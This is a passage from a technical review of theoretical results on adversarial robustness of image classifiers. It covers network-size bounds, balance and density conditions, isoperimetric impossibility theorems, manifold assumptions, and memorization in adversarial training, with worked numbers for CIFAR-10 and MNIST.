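The directions with the most variance were much less useful for new images. With the first 16 components, an ordinary network fitted at least 99% of the training images but was right on only about 43% of the test images. When Prach and Lampert added the components from the 513th onwards to these 16, clean test accuracy was 86%, but robust test accuracy was only 35%.

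Like the grid, CIFAR-10 therefore has small features that reveal the label and large ones that are hard to generalise from. But the resemblance was closest only after Prach and Lampert removed the intermediate components. One of their networks reached a certified robust accuracy of 61.7% on the full images, so the removed components probably contain much of the information a robust classifier can use.

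## Uneven probability over the inputs: what the balance condition does

The exponential bound on the grid assumes that every position is equally likely. In real data, some inputs are more likely than others, and a small network could have a tiny robust error if all its mistakes fell on inputs that almost never occur. Li and colleagues rule this out with a condition on the distribution that they call balance.

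### A minimum probability for every region

Let S be the set of inputs that can occur, and let m₀(E) be the probability of a region E when all inputs in S are equally likely. A distribution P is μ-balanced if

P(E) ≥ μ × m₀(E) for every region E of S with m₀(E) above zero

The number μ lies between 0 and 1, because S has probability 1 under both P and m₀. On a grid with G positions, the condition means that each position has probability at least μ/G. When μ = 1, only the uniform distribution satisfies the condition.

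Li and colleagues write out their proof for the uniform distribution and say that the extension "is not difficult". It takes one step. Subtract μ/G from the probability of every position. Nothing becomes negative, and the remainder adds up to 1 − μ. Dividing the remainder by 1 − μ gives another distribution Q, so

P = μ × uniform + (1 − μ) × Q

Sampling from P is therefore the same as sampling from the uniform distribution with probability μ and from Q otherwise. The robust error of any classifier f is the same weighted average:

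R_P(f, δ) = μ × R_uniform(f, δ) + (1 − μ) × R_Q(f, δ) ≥ μ × R_uniform(f, δ)

On a hard labelling, every network below the stated size has a uniform robust error of at least 10%, so its robust error under P is at least μ/10. For much smaller networks, whose VC dimension is at most a thousandth of G, the direct count gave a lower bound of 43% on the uniform robust error instead of 10%.

| μ | Bound from the proof's constant of 1/10 | Bound for much smaller networks | Highest bound possible with coin-toss labels |
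|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 43% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 21.5% | 25% |
| 0.01 | 0.1% | 0.43% | 0.5% |

The last column comes from a distribution whose free part Q lies entirely in class +1. A classifier that always outputs +1 then errs only on about half of the uniform part, so its robust error is about μ/2. No lower bound that holds for every μ-balanced distribution can exceed this, so a better proof would not remove the dependence on μ.

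### Two common positions, or half the grid

The 21-dimensional grid with coin-toss labels shows what happens when μ is tiny. Suppose 99.9% of the probability lies on two positions with opposite labels, whose first coordinates are 0.4 and 0.6, and the other 0.1% is spread evenly over the whole grid. The earlier two-parameter classifier, which compares the first coordinate with 0.5, is robust on both common positions at every radius below 0.1. On the rest of the grid it is wrong about half the time, so its total robust error is about 0.05%. Since μ = 0.001 for this distribution, the theorem gives a lower bound of 0.01%, which holds but is too small to matter in practice.

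The balance condition is sufficient for the lower bound but not necessary. A distribution that is uniform on half the positions has μ = 0, because the other half has no probability. Yet the counting argument still works on those G/2 positions. It gives a lower bound on the VC dimension of G/40 instead of G/20, or 2.4 × 10¹² instead of 4.8 × 10¹² in 21 dimensions.

More generally, suppose a share w of the probability is spread evenly over T positions. Every family of networks with a VC dimension below T/20 then has a robust error of at least w/10 for some labelling of those positions. T can be a tiny fraction of the grid. With 3,072 coordinates and the separation of CIFAR-10, a billionth of the positions is still about 8 × 10¹⁸³⁹.

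However, the T positions have to be fixed before the labels. Otherwise, someone could label the grid by coin toss and then keep only the positions where the label is +1 if the first coordinate is above 0.5 and −1 otherwise. These make up about half the grid, and the two-parameter classifier is perfectly robust on them. The balance condition rules out such a selection. It guarantees that a single hard labelling stays hard under every distribution with the given μ, even one chosen after the labels are known.

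### Balance and class shares

The balance condition constrains how probability is spread over the inputs, not how it is divided between the classes. If two positions with opposite labels each have probability one half, the class shares are equal, but μ is zero on any grid with more than two positions. Conversely, if all positions are equally likely and a tenth of them have label +1, μ is 1 although the class shares are 9 to 1.

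Under the balance condition, a class that occupies a fraction a of the grid positions must have a total probability of at least μa. With coin-toss labels, a is about one half, so at μ = 0.1 neither class can fall below about 5%. A class at this minimum must be spread evenly over its positions, since each of them then has the minimum probability.

In a hard labelling, each class must also contain at least a tenth of the grid positions, because the small networks include the constant classifiers, and these must err on at least a tenth of the positions. Each class therefore has at least μ/10 of the probability.

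None of this protects the smaller class from errors, because the bound limits only the average robust error. A classifier can make all its errors in that class, and the best robust classifier nearly does when Gaussian classes have very unequal sizes.

### Classes spread over a sphere

Li and colleagues remark that their definition of balance had already appeared in an earlier impossibility theorem, from *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* by Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018). That theorem restricts how uneven the distribution may be, but in the opposite direction.

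The inputs in this theorem lie on the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions, and the perturbation is measured along the surface. Let U be the highest density of a class anywhere on the sphere, relative to the uniform density. A class spread evenly over half the sphere has U = 2, and one concentrated in a millionth of it has U of at least a million. Take any classifier, and any class to which it assigns at most half the sphere. The robust error on that class is at least

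1 − U × √(π/8) × e^(−(d−1)δ²/2)

With d = 3,072 and δ = 0.1, the factor multiplying U is about 1.3 × 10⁻⁷. For U = 2, the classifier is robust on at most about 3 in 10 million examples of the class. For U = 10⁶, the theorem still implies a robust error of at least about 87%, but for U = 10⁷ it gives no useful bound. A distance of 0.1 is short on this sphere, where two random points are typically about 1.57 apart.

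Most of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to the boundary of any large region. Suppose the classifier splits the sphere in half at the equator, according to the sign of one coordinate. The squares of all 3,072 coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate has size 1/√3,072, or 0.018. Nearly every point is therefore within a few hundredths of the equator, and a step of 0.1 can take it across.

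For other shapes, Shafahi and colleagues use an isoperimetric inequality. If a region covers at least half the sphere, enlarging it by a given distance makes it at least as large as a half sphere enlarged by the same distance. If the classifier assigns class c at most half the sphere, all other labels together cover at least half. Enlarging their region by δ covers everything except a tiny remainder, and the classifier is both right about class c and robust only in this remainder. The probability that an input from class c falls in the remainder is at most U times the remainder's uniform probability, and subtracting this from 1 gives the bound.

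The theorem has to exempt a class to which the classifier assigns more than half the sphere, because a constant classifier never errs on the class it outputs. At most one class can be exempt. With ten equally likely classes of moderate density, at least nine have a robust error close to 1, so the average is close to 0.9 or higher, and a constant classifier has an average of exactly 0.9. With two classes in the ratio 9 to 1, the lower bound on the average is only about 0.1, which is again the error of the better constant classifier. The argument does not depend on network size, so it applies to every classifier.

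### A floor and a ceiling on probability

The earlier remark by Li and colleagues is therefore mistaken. Their μ gives a lower bound on the probability of every region, relative to the uniform distribution over the inputs that can occur, such as the grid. The U of Shafahi and colleagues gives an upper bound, relative to the uniform distribution over the whole sphere, including places where no data fall.

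Neither condition implies the other, even on the same set. A distribution that is uniform on half the grid has a ceiling of 2 and a floor of 0. If half the probability is spread evenly over the whole grid and the other half is on a single position, the floor is 0.5 and the ceiling is about G/2.

Suppose a classifier makes a robust error on a fraction e of the set, measured under the uniform distribution. With the floor, the misclassified part has probability at least μe. With the ceiling, the correctly classified part has probability at most U(1 − e), so the robust error is at least 1 − U(1 − e).

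| Uniform robust error e | Floor μ = 0.5 | Ceiling U = 2 | Ceiling U = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 45% | 80% | 0 |
| 99.99% | 50% | 99.98% | 90% |

If a classifier has any error under the uniform distribution, the floor guarantees that it also has some error under P. The ceiling gives a useful bound only when the classifier fails almost everywhere, but that bound then holds even for very uneven distributions. On the grid, the proof shows that a small network fails on a tenth of the positions but doesn't identify which tenth, so it needs the floor. With e = 0.1, a ceiling would give a positive bound only for U below 1.11. On the sphere, every classifier fails on nearly the whole of some class's possible range. It could avoid a high error on that class only if the data were concentrated in the small remainder, which a ceiling prevents.

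### The cube and the l-infinity norm

Images with pixel values from 0 to 1 lie in a cube, and Shafahi and colleagues prove a second theorem for this case. No single shape is the worst case in a cube, as the half sphere is on a sphere, so they start from Gaussian noise, for which the worst region of a given probability is a half-space (everything on one side of a hyperplane). Applying the cumulative normal distribution to each coordinate turns a Gaussian point into a uniform point in the cube. This map multiplies distances by at most 1/√(2π), or about 0.4, so the Gaussian result also applies to the cube.

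With Q(t) again the upper tail of the standard normal distribution, and U now the highest density of the class in the cube, the robust error on any class that receives at most half the cube is at least

1 − U × Q(√(2π) × δ)

for perturbations of Euclidean length δ. The theorem as printed replaces Q with a simpler upper bound and has a wrong exponent. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality*, give the corrected version, with e^(−πδ²)/(2πδ) in place of Q.

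An l-infinity perturbation that changes all 3,072 coordinates by 0.031 has Euclidean length 1.72. For a Euclidean adversary with this radius, the theorem gives a robust error of at least 99.998% on the class when U = 2. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extend the argument to an adversary who wants one particular wrong label. If the classifier assigns that label to at least a thousandth of the cube, the adversary needs to increase the perturbation's Euclidean length by at most about 1.5. Two random points in this cube are typically 22.6 apart, so by comparison most points lie fairly close to every region of moderate volume.

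The same formula holds for the l-infinity norm, with the l-infinity radius in place of the Euclidean one, because the l-infinity ball of radius δ contains the Euclidean ball of radius δ. At δ = 0.031, Q(√(2π) × δ) is 0.469, so the lower bound on robust error is 6.2% for U = 2 and zero for U above 2.13.

Shafahi and colleagues point out that this weakness does not come from the proof. In the earlier example, where a point's label depends on whether its first coordinate exceeds 0.5, the robust error is 2δ, or 6.2% at this radius, so the bound is almost exact. An l-infinity adversary can change every coordinate, but only by 0.031 each, and a classifier that reads a single coordinate is affected by only one of these changes. A Euclidean adversary can apply its whole perturbation, of length 1.72, to that coordinate, and an adversary who may replace a limited number of coordinates can change it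 completely. Another of their theorems shows that changing 300 of the 3,072 coordinates is enough to fool any classifier on all but about one in a trillion examples of a class with U = 2 that occupies at most half the cube.

Other classifiers on the same cube are far more vulnerable to l-infinity perturbations. One example labels each point by whether the sum of its 3,072 coordinates exceeds 1,536. The sum has a standard deviation of only 16, and the adversary can move it by 95, which is enough to change the label of nearly every point. A lower bound for all classifiers has to hold for the least vulnerable one, which on the cube uses few coordinates.

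The bound is stronger when there are many classes. With a thousand classes, at least one receives no more than a thousandth of the cube. If that class is spread evenly over a thousandth of the cube, the version of the theorem for small regions gives a robust error of at least 23% at δ = 0.031.

The l-infinity guarantee looks much stronger on the sphere, where the bound for distances along the surface also holds for l-infinity distance. Most of that difference comes from scale. A typical coordinate on the sphere has size 0.018, so an l-infinity radius of 0.1 lets it change by more than five times its size. On the cube, a radius that large relative to a typical coordinate would exceed the whole range of brightness.

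### Density and separation

Classes with positive density over the whole cube touch each other, so their separation is zero and no classifier is perfectly robust. If the classes are separated, the nearest-class rule has zero robust error for every radius δ below half the separation. The theorem's lower bound on robust error must then be zero or negative for each such δ, so at least one class must have a density U of at least 1/Q(√(2π) × δ).

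This requirement is mild in the l-infinity norm. If the full CIFAR-10 classes were 0.212 apart, as the training images are, some class would need a density of at least 2.5, and two slabs separated by 0.212 come close to this minimum. The requirement is severe in the Euclidean norm. Pydi and Jog's sample of cats and dogs contained no conflicting pair at a Euclidean radius of 3. If the full classes also had no conflicting pair at that radius, at least one would need a density above 10¹³ somewhere, so data that fill the cube at moderate density cannot have such a gap.

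Points drawn evenly from the cube would also lie far apart in a sample, so the measured distances do not prove that real classes are this concentrated. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues provide more direct evidence by estimating how much of the cube an image class occupies. They used photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food, and pictures from ten image generators, treating each generator as a class. For each class, they fitted a box aligned with the class's principal components around the images and computed the box's volume.

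At 32 × 32 pixels, the average box for a seed class has a volume of about e^(−0.80 × 3,072), or 10⁻¹⁰⁶⁷, so the density of such a class must exceed 10¹⁰⁶⁷ somewhere. The theorem would then be vacuous unless the mean squared change per coordinate exceeded 0.80/π, or about 0.25. This is a typical change of half the brightness range, enough to turn any image grey. The successful attacks in the experiments typically needed mean squared changes of 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶, so the theorem does not explain them.

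The volume estimates are rough. The team had only 300 original images per seed class and produced at least 30,000 per class by flipping, cropping, filtering and otherwise altering them. At 96 × 96 pixels, each image has 27,648 coordinates, so there are barely more images than coordinates, and the narrowest sides of the box probably come out too short. But the conclusion does not depend on precise volumes. At a mean squared change of 10⁻⁴ and 3,072 coordinates, the theorem gives a positive bound only if the density stays below about 12, which requires the class to fill at least a twelfth of the cube.

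Shafahi and colleagues anticipated the problem of extremely high density and suggested adding a little random noise to each image, so that the class occupies a positive volume. This makes the density finite but can leave it enormous. Noise of up to 0.031 per coordinate spreads one image over a box with sides of 0.062, where the density is about 10³⁷⁰⁹.

High density is necessary for robustness but does not guarantee it. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues describe a theorem by Pal and co-workers that says a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has most of its probability in a volume that shrinks exponentially as the dimension grows. But two classes could both be concentrated in the same small volume and overlap completely. Pal and co-workers' sufficient condition therefore also requires the classes to be separated, which is much harder to check for real images.

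The grid of Li and colleagues is an extreme case of such concentration. Its points have no volume, so U is infinite and the theorem on the cube gives no bound. The nearest-class rule is in fact perfectly robust on this grid. The theorem on network size still applies because its lower bound concerns only the grid.

### Higher resolution

If the density stayed fixed, the bounds would make robustness impossible as the dimension grows, because the exponent on the sphere contains d, and on the cube an adversary allowed a fixed mean squared change per coordinate can move an input a Euclidean distance proportional to √d. But the density of real images also rises with resolution, because neighbouring pixels are nearly equal. In the seed photographs, the exponent per coordinate grew from 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 × 96.

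Shafahi and colleagues described a case where the two effects cancel exactly. They enlarged MNIST images by replacing each pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels. A classifier for the large images can average each block and pass the result to a classifier for the small ones. Averaging divides the Euclidean length of a perturbation by at least b, so the large-image classifier can withstand perturbations b times as long, which have the same mean squared change per pixel. A classifier for small images can likewise enlarge them and use a classifier for large images, so neither size is easier to make robust. The same reasoning works for the l-infinity norm with an unchanged radius, because averaging never increases the largest change.

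Trained networks behave differently. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks on images from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels, some with adversarial training or other defences. For the most robust network at each resolution, they measured the mean squared change that was enough to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. This change fell between the lowest and highest resolutions, from 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ to 5.7 × 10⁻⁵ on the food photographs and from 7.1 × 10⁻⁵ to 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ on the generated pictures.

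The team leaves open whether the geometry of the data or the design of the networks is responsible. The averaging argument suggests that geometry alone is not. A designer could shrink each large image by averaging and then use the more robust low-resolution network. This combination would tolerate about the same mean squared change in the large image as the network tolerates in the small one. The argument does not fit the experiments exactly, because the team shrank its images by interpolation and the low-resolution networks were usually less accurate on unperturbed images. Still, if shrinking the input largely avoids the loss of robustness, that loss is not a limit on every classifier.

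Dimension also doesn't explain the difference between MNIST and CIFAR-10. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST images to 3,136 coordinates, close to CIFAR-10's 3,072, and the CIFAR-10 networks were still much easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. The researchers suggest that photographs are more varied than digits, so their classes have a lower density and a higher unavoidable error. The theorem also links lower density to higher unavoidable error, but they did not measure either density, and the theorem gives no bound at densities like those of the seed photographs.

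An isoperimetric argument also works without any condition on the data if the network is random. In *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks*, Daniely (2025) fixes one input and draws the first-layer weights from a distribution that is the same in every direction, as is common before training. Rotating the weights then has the same effect as rotating the input, so the fixed input behaves like a random point on a sphere. For a fully connected network with 3,072 inputs and suitably symmetric units, the theorem shows that, with probability at least 97%, some perturbation of at most 22% of the input's Euclidean length changes the sign of the output. This holds for any input, but only before training has adapted the weights to the data.

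## Data on a low-dimensional surface or with smooth labels

Unlike photographs, the grid that requires an exponentially large network extends in d − 1 independent directions and has labels that follow no pattern. A robust network might therefore be much smaller if the inputs lie on a low-dimensional surface, or if the label changes only gradually as the input changes.

### Surfaces of few dimensions

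A k-dimensional surface looks like flat k-dimensional space near each of its points, whatever the dimension of the surrounding space. Pictures of a cup on a turntable form a curve (k = 1), because a single angle determines every pixel. Li and colleagues assume that k is far smaller than d, and they cite work that compressed the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit to about 10 numbers.

For any two 2ε-separated classes on such a surface and any radius δ below ε, they prove that some ReLU network with about

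(√d/(ε − δ))^(C·k·log d)

parameters has zero robust error, where C is a constant. For classes anywhere in the cube, their bound was (1/(ε − δ))^d. Four steps produce the smaller network:

1. Cover the surface with small balls, so that the part inside each ball is nearly flat.
2. Project each part onto about k·log d random directions, which shrinks all distances within it by nearly the same factor.
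3. Approximate the distance-based classifier on each projection. The shrinking makes this classifier steeper by a factor of up to about √d, which is why √d appears in the formula.
4. Blend the results with weights that add up to 1 at every point of the surface. A small network must be able to compute these weights, which is an extra condition on the surface.

Li and colleagues summarise the bound as exponential in k, but it also contains log d and √d terms, which make the number of parameters grow faster than any power of d even when k is fixed. On MNIST, with k = 10, δ = 0.1 and every unknown constant set to 1, the formula gives about 10¹³⁴ parameters, compared with about 10⁴⁴⁸ from the general bound.

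The bound also depends on the surface's volume and how sharply it bends, because these determine how many balls are needed to cover it. A low dimension alone does not guarantee a small bound. In 21 dimensions, a smooth curve can wind through every point whose coordinates are multiples of 0.2. The earlier lower bound for clean classification, which used arbitrary labels on these points, then applies to a one-dimensional surface. This is consistent with the theorem because the curve's length, which is its volume, is more than 10¹⁵ units.

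### The lower bound on a surface

Li and colleagues also prove a lower bound for surfaces. They assume non-negative Ricci curvature, a condition under which a ball on the surface has at most the volume of a flat ball with the same radius. Some pair of 2ε-separated classes on the surface then requires about

( √(k/d) / (2ε) )^(k/2)

parameters. On these classes, every smaller network has a robust error of at least a constant times μ under every μ-balanced distribution.

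The paper concludes that exponential growth in k is inevitable, but its lower bound supports this only when k is large. The bound exceeds 1 only if k is greater than 4ε²d, which is about 426 for MNIST's dimension and separation and 138 for CIFAR-10's. For k = 10 on MNIST, the lower bound is less than one parameter, while the upper bound is about 10¹³⁴. At a fixed separation, the theorem therefore establishes exponential growth only for surfaces whose dimension k is a fixed fraction of d.

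The theorem also requires the surface to have a minimum size, but its statement omits this condition. A sphere less than 2ε across meets the stated conditions, but all its points are less than 2ε apart, so it cannot contain two separated classes.

The theorem also does not state that a small network could classify these classes accurately without an adversary, although a small network can do so on the grid beside a hyperplane.

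### Perturbations that leave the surface

The upper bound applies to an adversary that can move an input only to other points on the surface. An l-infinity attack on an image can also move it off the surface, for example by raising one pixel's value and lowering the next, which produces speckled patterns that no camera would record. If digits occupy a 10-dimensional surface in a 784-dimensional pixel space, the other 774 dimensions lead away from it.

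The proof controls the network's output only on the surface. For example, suppose all inputs lie on the line x₂ = 0.5 in the plane, with x₁ at most 0.3 for class −1 and at least 0.7 for class +1. A network outputs the sign of

(x₁ − 0.5) + 10(x₂ − 0.5)

On the line, the second term is zero, so perturbations along the line cannot change the label at any radius below 0.2. An adversary who may leave the line can lower both coordinates by δ, which lowers the sum by 11δ. The label of the input (0.7, 0.5) then changes at a radius just above 0.018.

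In this example, the designer could remove the second term, but the grid beside a hyperplane has no such easy repair. The grid is a finite set of points, so it is a surface of dimension zero. An adversary who must stay on it cannot move any input by less than 2ε, so comparing the last coordinate with 1/2 gives zero robust error with two parameters. The grid therefore requires exponentially many parameters only because perturbations can move inputs off it.

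Moving each perturbed input to the nearest surface point, so that ordinary attacks become attacks on the surface, gives no useful guarantee in general for l-infinity attacks. A change of 0.1 in each of 784 pixels has Euclidean length 2.8, so the nearest surface point can be up to 5.6 from the original image. A change of that size could set a single pixel to any value, and the nearest point may belong to the other class.

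Prach and Lampert's experiments with principal components showed that trained networks can use directions in which the data hardly vary. An adversary can easily overwrite the input's components along those directions.

### Smooth and confident labels

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, put the extra structure into the labels. They allow noisy labels and write η(x) for the probability that input x has label +1. Their theorem on classification assumes the following:

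- Inputs more likely to be +1 lie at least 2δ from inputs more likely to be −1.
- η(x) differs from 1/2 by more than a constant ζ at every input, so no input is close to a coin toss.
- η is smooth, with a whole number α that measures how many orders of derivatives remain bounded.
- The distribution has both a floor and a ceiling on its density, relative to the uniform distribution over the possible inputs.
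- The radius δ is less than a sixth of the smallest distance between any two training inputs, including inputs of the same class.

Under these conditions, they prove that some networks with about

(1/ζ)^(d/α) + N

nonzero parameters minimise the adversarial training loss on N examples and also have almost the lowest possible robust test error. To get the more likely label right, a network only has to approximate η to within ζ, and smoother functions take fewer parameters to approximate. The other N parameters let the network fit each training label, including the wrong ones, throughout the ball around its input.

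Smoothness has to be extreme before the first term becomes small. With d = 3,072 and ζ = 0.4, the formula gives these values.

| Smoothness α | (1/ζ)^(d/α) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10¹²²² |
| 10 | 2 × 10¹²² |
| 100 | 2 × 10¹² |
| 1,000 | 17 |

The size is therefore still exponential in d unless α grows roughly in proportion to d. The theorem also omits a constant whose dependence on d, α and η is unspecified.

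The result avoids the grid argument mainly because Shi and colleagues allow a perturbed input only if it is itself a possible input. The hyperplane in the grid contains no possible inputs, so the adversary cannot use it. The upper bound for surfaces has the same restriction, so neither result is informative about ordinary l-infinity attacks.

The smoothness assumption addresses a different obstacle, which is that arbitrary labels on a full grid of well-separated points require an exponentially large network even for clean classification. If five neighbouring points on a line are 2ε apart and have alternating labels, the fourth derivative of any smooth function that fits them must reach at least ζ/ε⁴ somewhere on the line, which is 4,000 for ζ = 0.4 and ε = 0.1. However, Shi and colleagues measure smoothness only at possible inputs. A function equal to 0.9 on one class and 0.1 on the other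 has no slope within either class, so it meets their condition for any labelling of separated classes. The theorem can be consistent with the lower bound for arbitrary labels only if the omitted constant grows when η has to change steeply across the gaps between classes.

The condition on the radius excludes 0.031, the usual radius for CIFAR-10. In their test with random labels, Yang and colleagues found two training images only 0.125 apart, so the radius would have to be below 0.021. Shi and colleagues consider the condition mild because the upper limit on the distance between training inputs is large in high dimensions, but the actual distances are smaller.

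Where the theorem applies, the extra robust error is tiny. A memorized wrong label affects only new inputs within 2δ of the training input, so the extra error is at most about 3U(4δ)^d·N, where U is the upper bound on the density. With 50,000 examples, 3,072 coordinates and δ = 0.02, this is below U × 10⁻³³⁶⁰. Shi and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same order in δ, d and N when labels are noisy, and they call a gap between clean and robust error inevitable. Unless the density is extremely high, this gap is too small to explain robust errors of 26% or more. The theorem also shows only that some of the networks that minimise the training loss are good, and training may reach others.

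Smooth labels are not necessary for a small robust network either, as the chessboard labelling showed. *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* gives a simpler example, with d points along the diagonal of the cube and alternating labels. A two-layer ReLU network needs at least d/2 hidden units to label them all correctly. A network with sine units needs only one, which adds up the coordinates and applies a sine whose sign alternates with the labels. This unit is also perfectly robust at every ratio ρ below 1, because an adversary with a radius below ε changes the sum by less than a quarter of the sine's period. Whether a pattern reduces the network size depends on which functions the network can compute with few units.

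### A clean classifier with memorized balls

Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 can bring the robust training error close to zero while the robust test error stays near 50% and the clean test error below 20%. Li and Li (2023), in *Why Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting Both Happen in Adversarial Training*, describe a classifier with this combination of errors. It starts from a classifier f_clean that is accurate on ordinary inputs but not on perturbed ones:

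f(x) = f_clean(x) × 1{x is in no training ball} + the sum over i of yᵢ × 1{x is in B(xᵢ, δ)}

Here 1{…} is 1 if the condition in the braces holds and 0 otherwise. The classifier outputs a training input's label inside the ball around that input and agrees with f_clean everywhere else.

If the classes are separated and δ is below ε, balls of opposite classes do not overlap, so the robust training error is zero. A new input inside a training ball belongs to the same class as the ball's centre, so the clean test error is no higher than that of f_clean. But the training balls cover few of the points that an adversary can reach from a new input, and at the other points the classifier is as fragile as f_clean.

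Suppose the inputs in the 21-dimensional grid lie 0.01 from the hyperplane, with δ = 0.04 and 50,000 training examples. A network that compares the last coordinate with 1/2 and adds bumps around the training examples needs about a million parameters. Its clean error and robust training error are zero, but its robust test error is almost 1 because the bumps protect only the few positions in the training set.

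In general, Li and Li assume that f_clean has size polynomial in d, and the memorized balls add about Nd parameters. Low robust test error can require exponential size on the same kind of data. They suggest that adversarial training memorizes balls because doing so takes far fewer parameters.

To test the effect of size, they trained networks of several widths on perturbed images, with a radius of 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. The first column gives each network's width as a multiple of the smallest network's width.

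| Network | Clean test accuracy | Robust test accuracy | Robust training accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1, 4 and 8 | 11.35% | 11.35% | 11.70% |
| MNIST, 12 | 95.06% | 77.96% | 99.30% |
| MNIST, 16 | 94.85% | 83.43% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10, 1 | 82.56% | 43.39% | 64.19% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 | 84.92% | 43.74% | 79.82% |
| CIFAR-10, 5 | 85.83% | 46.25% | 97.37% |
| CIFAR-10, 10 | 86.05% | 50.08% | 99.57% |

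The three smallest MNIST networks output the same digit for every image, although they become accurate classifiers with ordinary training. This fits the idea that robustness requires more parameters, but it does not prove that the small networks cannot represent a better solution.

On CIFAR-10, the widest network has 35 points more robust training accuracy than the narrowest but only 7 points more robust test accuracy, so most of the additional fit is memorization, as Li and Li's account predicts. But the formula does not describe the whole network. An ordinarily trained network has a robust accuracy of about zero, and adding memorized balls to it would leave robust test accuracy near zero. The networks compared here reach 43% to 50%, so they have also learned something robust that carries over to new images.

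### How training can lead to memorization

Li and Li also prove that gradient descent, the standard iterative method for reducing training loss, reaches such a solution in a simplified model. Each input consists of several patches. One patch contains a signal, a fixed vector of length α whose sign is set by the label, and the others contain random noise perpendicular to it. During training, the adversary may only shorten the signal, by a Euclidean distance δ slightly less than α. A classifier that read only the signal would still be correct, because a little of the signal always remains.

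A two-layer network first learns the signal until it classifies unperturbed inputs correctly. It then learns little more of the signal, because the perturbed examples contain hardly any of it, and reduces the remaining loss by memorizing the noise in each training example. After training, its clean test error and robust training error are close to zero, but its robust test error is close to one half or higher.

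The proof covers an adversary who removes nearly the whole signal, which is far stronger than the usual adversary on CIFAR-10, where the robustness ratio is 0.29. In the paper's simulation with 20 training examples, the network had 100% robust training accuracy, 98.5% clean test accuracy and 17.5% robust test accuracy. But the signal length and the radius were both 10, so an adversary could erase the signal completely and no classifier could exceed 50% robust accuracy. At least half of the robust test error therefore did not come from memorization.

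*Generalizability of Neural Networks* treats ordinary training, in which the network never sees perturbed examples. It considers two-layer networks whose weights all lie between −1 and 1, and measures the margin, the network's output multiplied by the correct label. Suppose a network of width W can reach a margin of c₀ on every training example, but no network of that width can exceed an average margin of c₁ once the training set also includes certain perturbed copies. Every wider network that minimises the ordinary training loss then has a robust error of at least about

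(c₀ − 2c₁)/(dW)

up to a constant factor and some correction terms. The largest output such a network can produce is about dW, so the bound is substantial only if c₀ is a sizeable fraction of that maximum.

The paper cites the grid of Li and colleagues as a case where a small radius makes perturbed data much harder to fit. If the network relies on the last coordinate of this grid, its margin is at most W times the distance from the hyperplane. At a distance of 0.01 in 21 dimensions, the formula gives at most about 0.0005, but a classifier that uses only this coordinate has a robust error of 1 once the radius exceeds 0.01.
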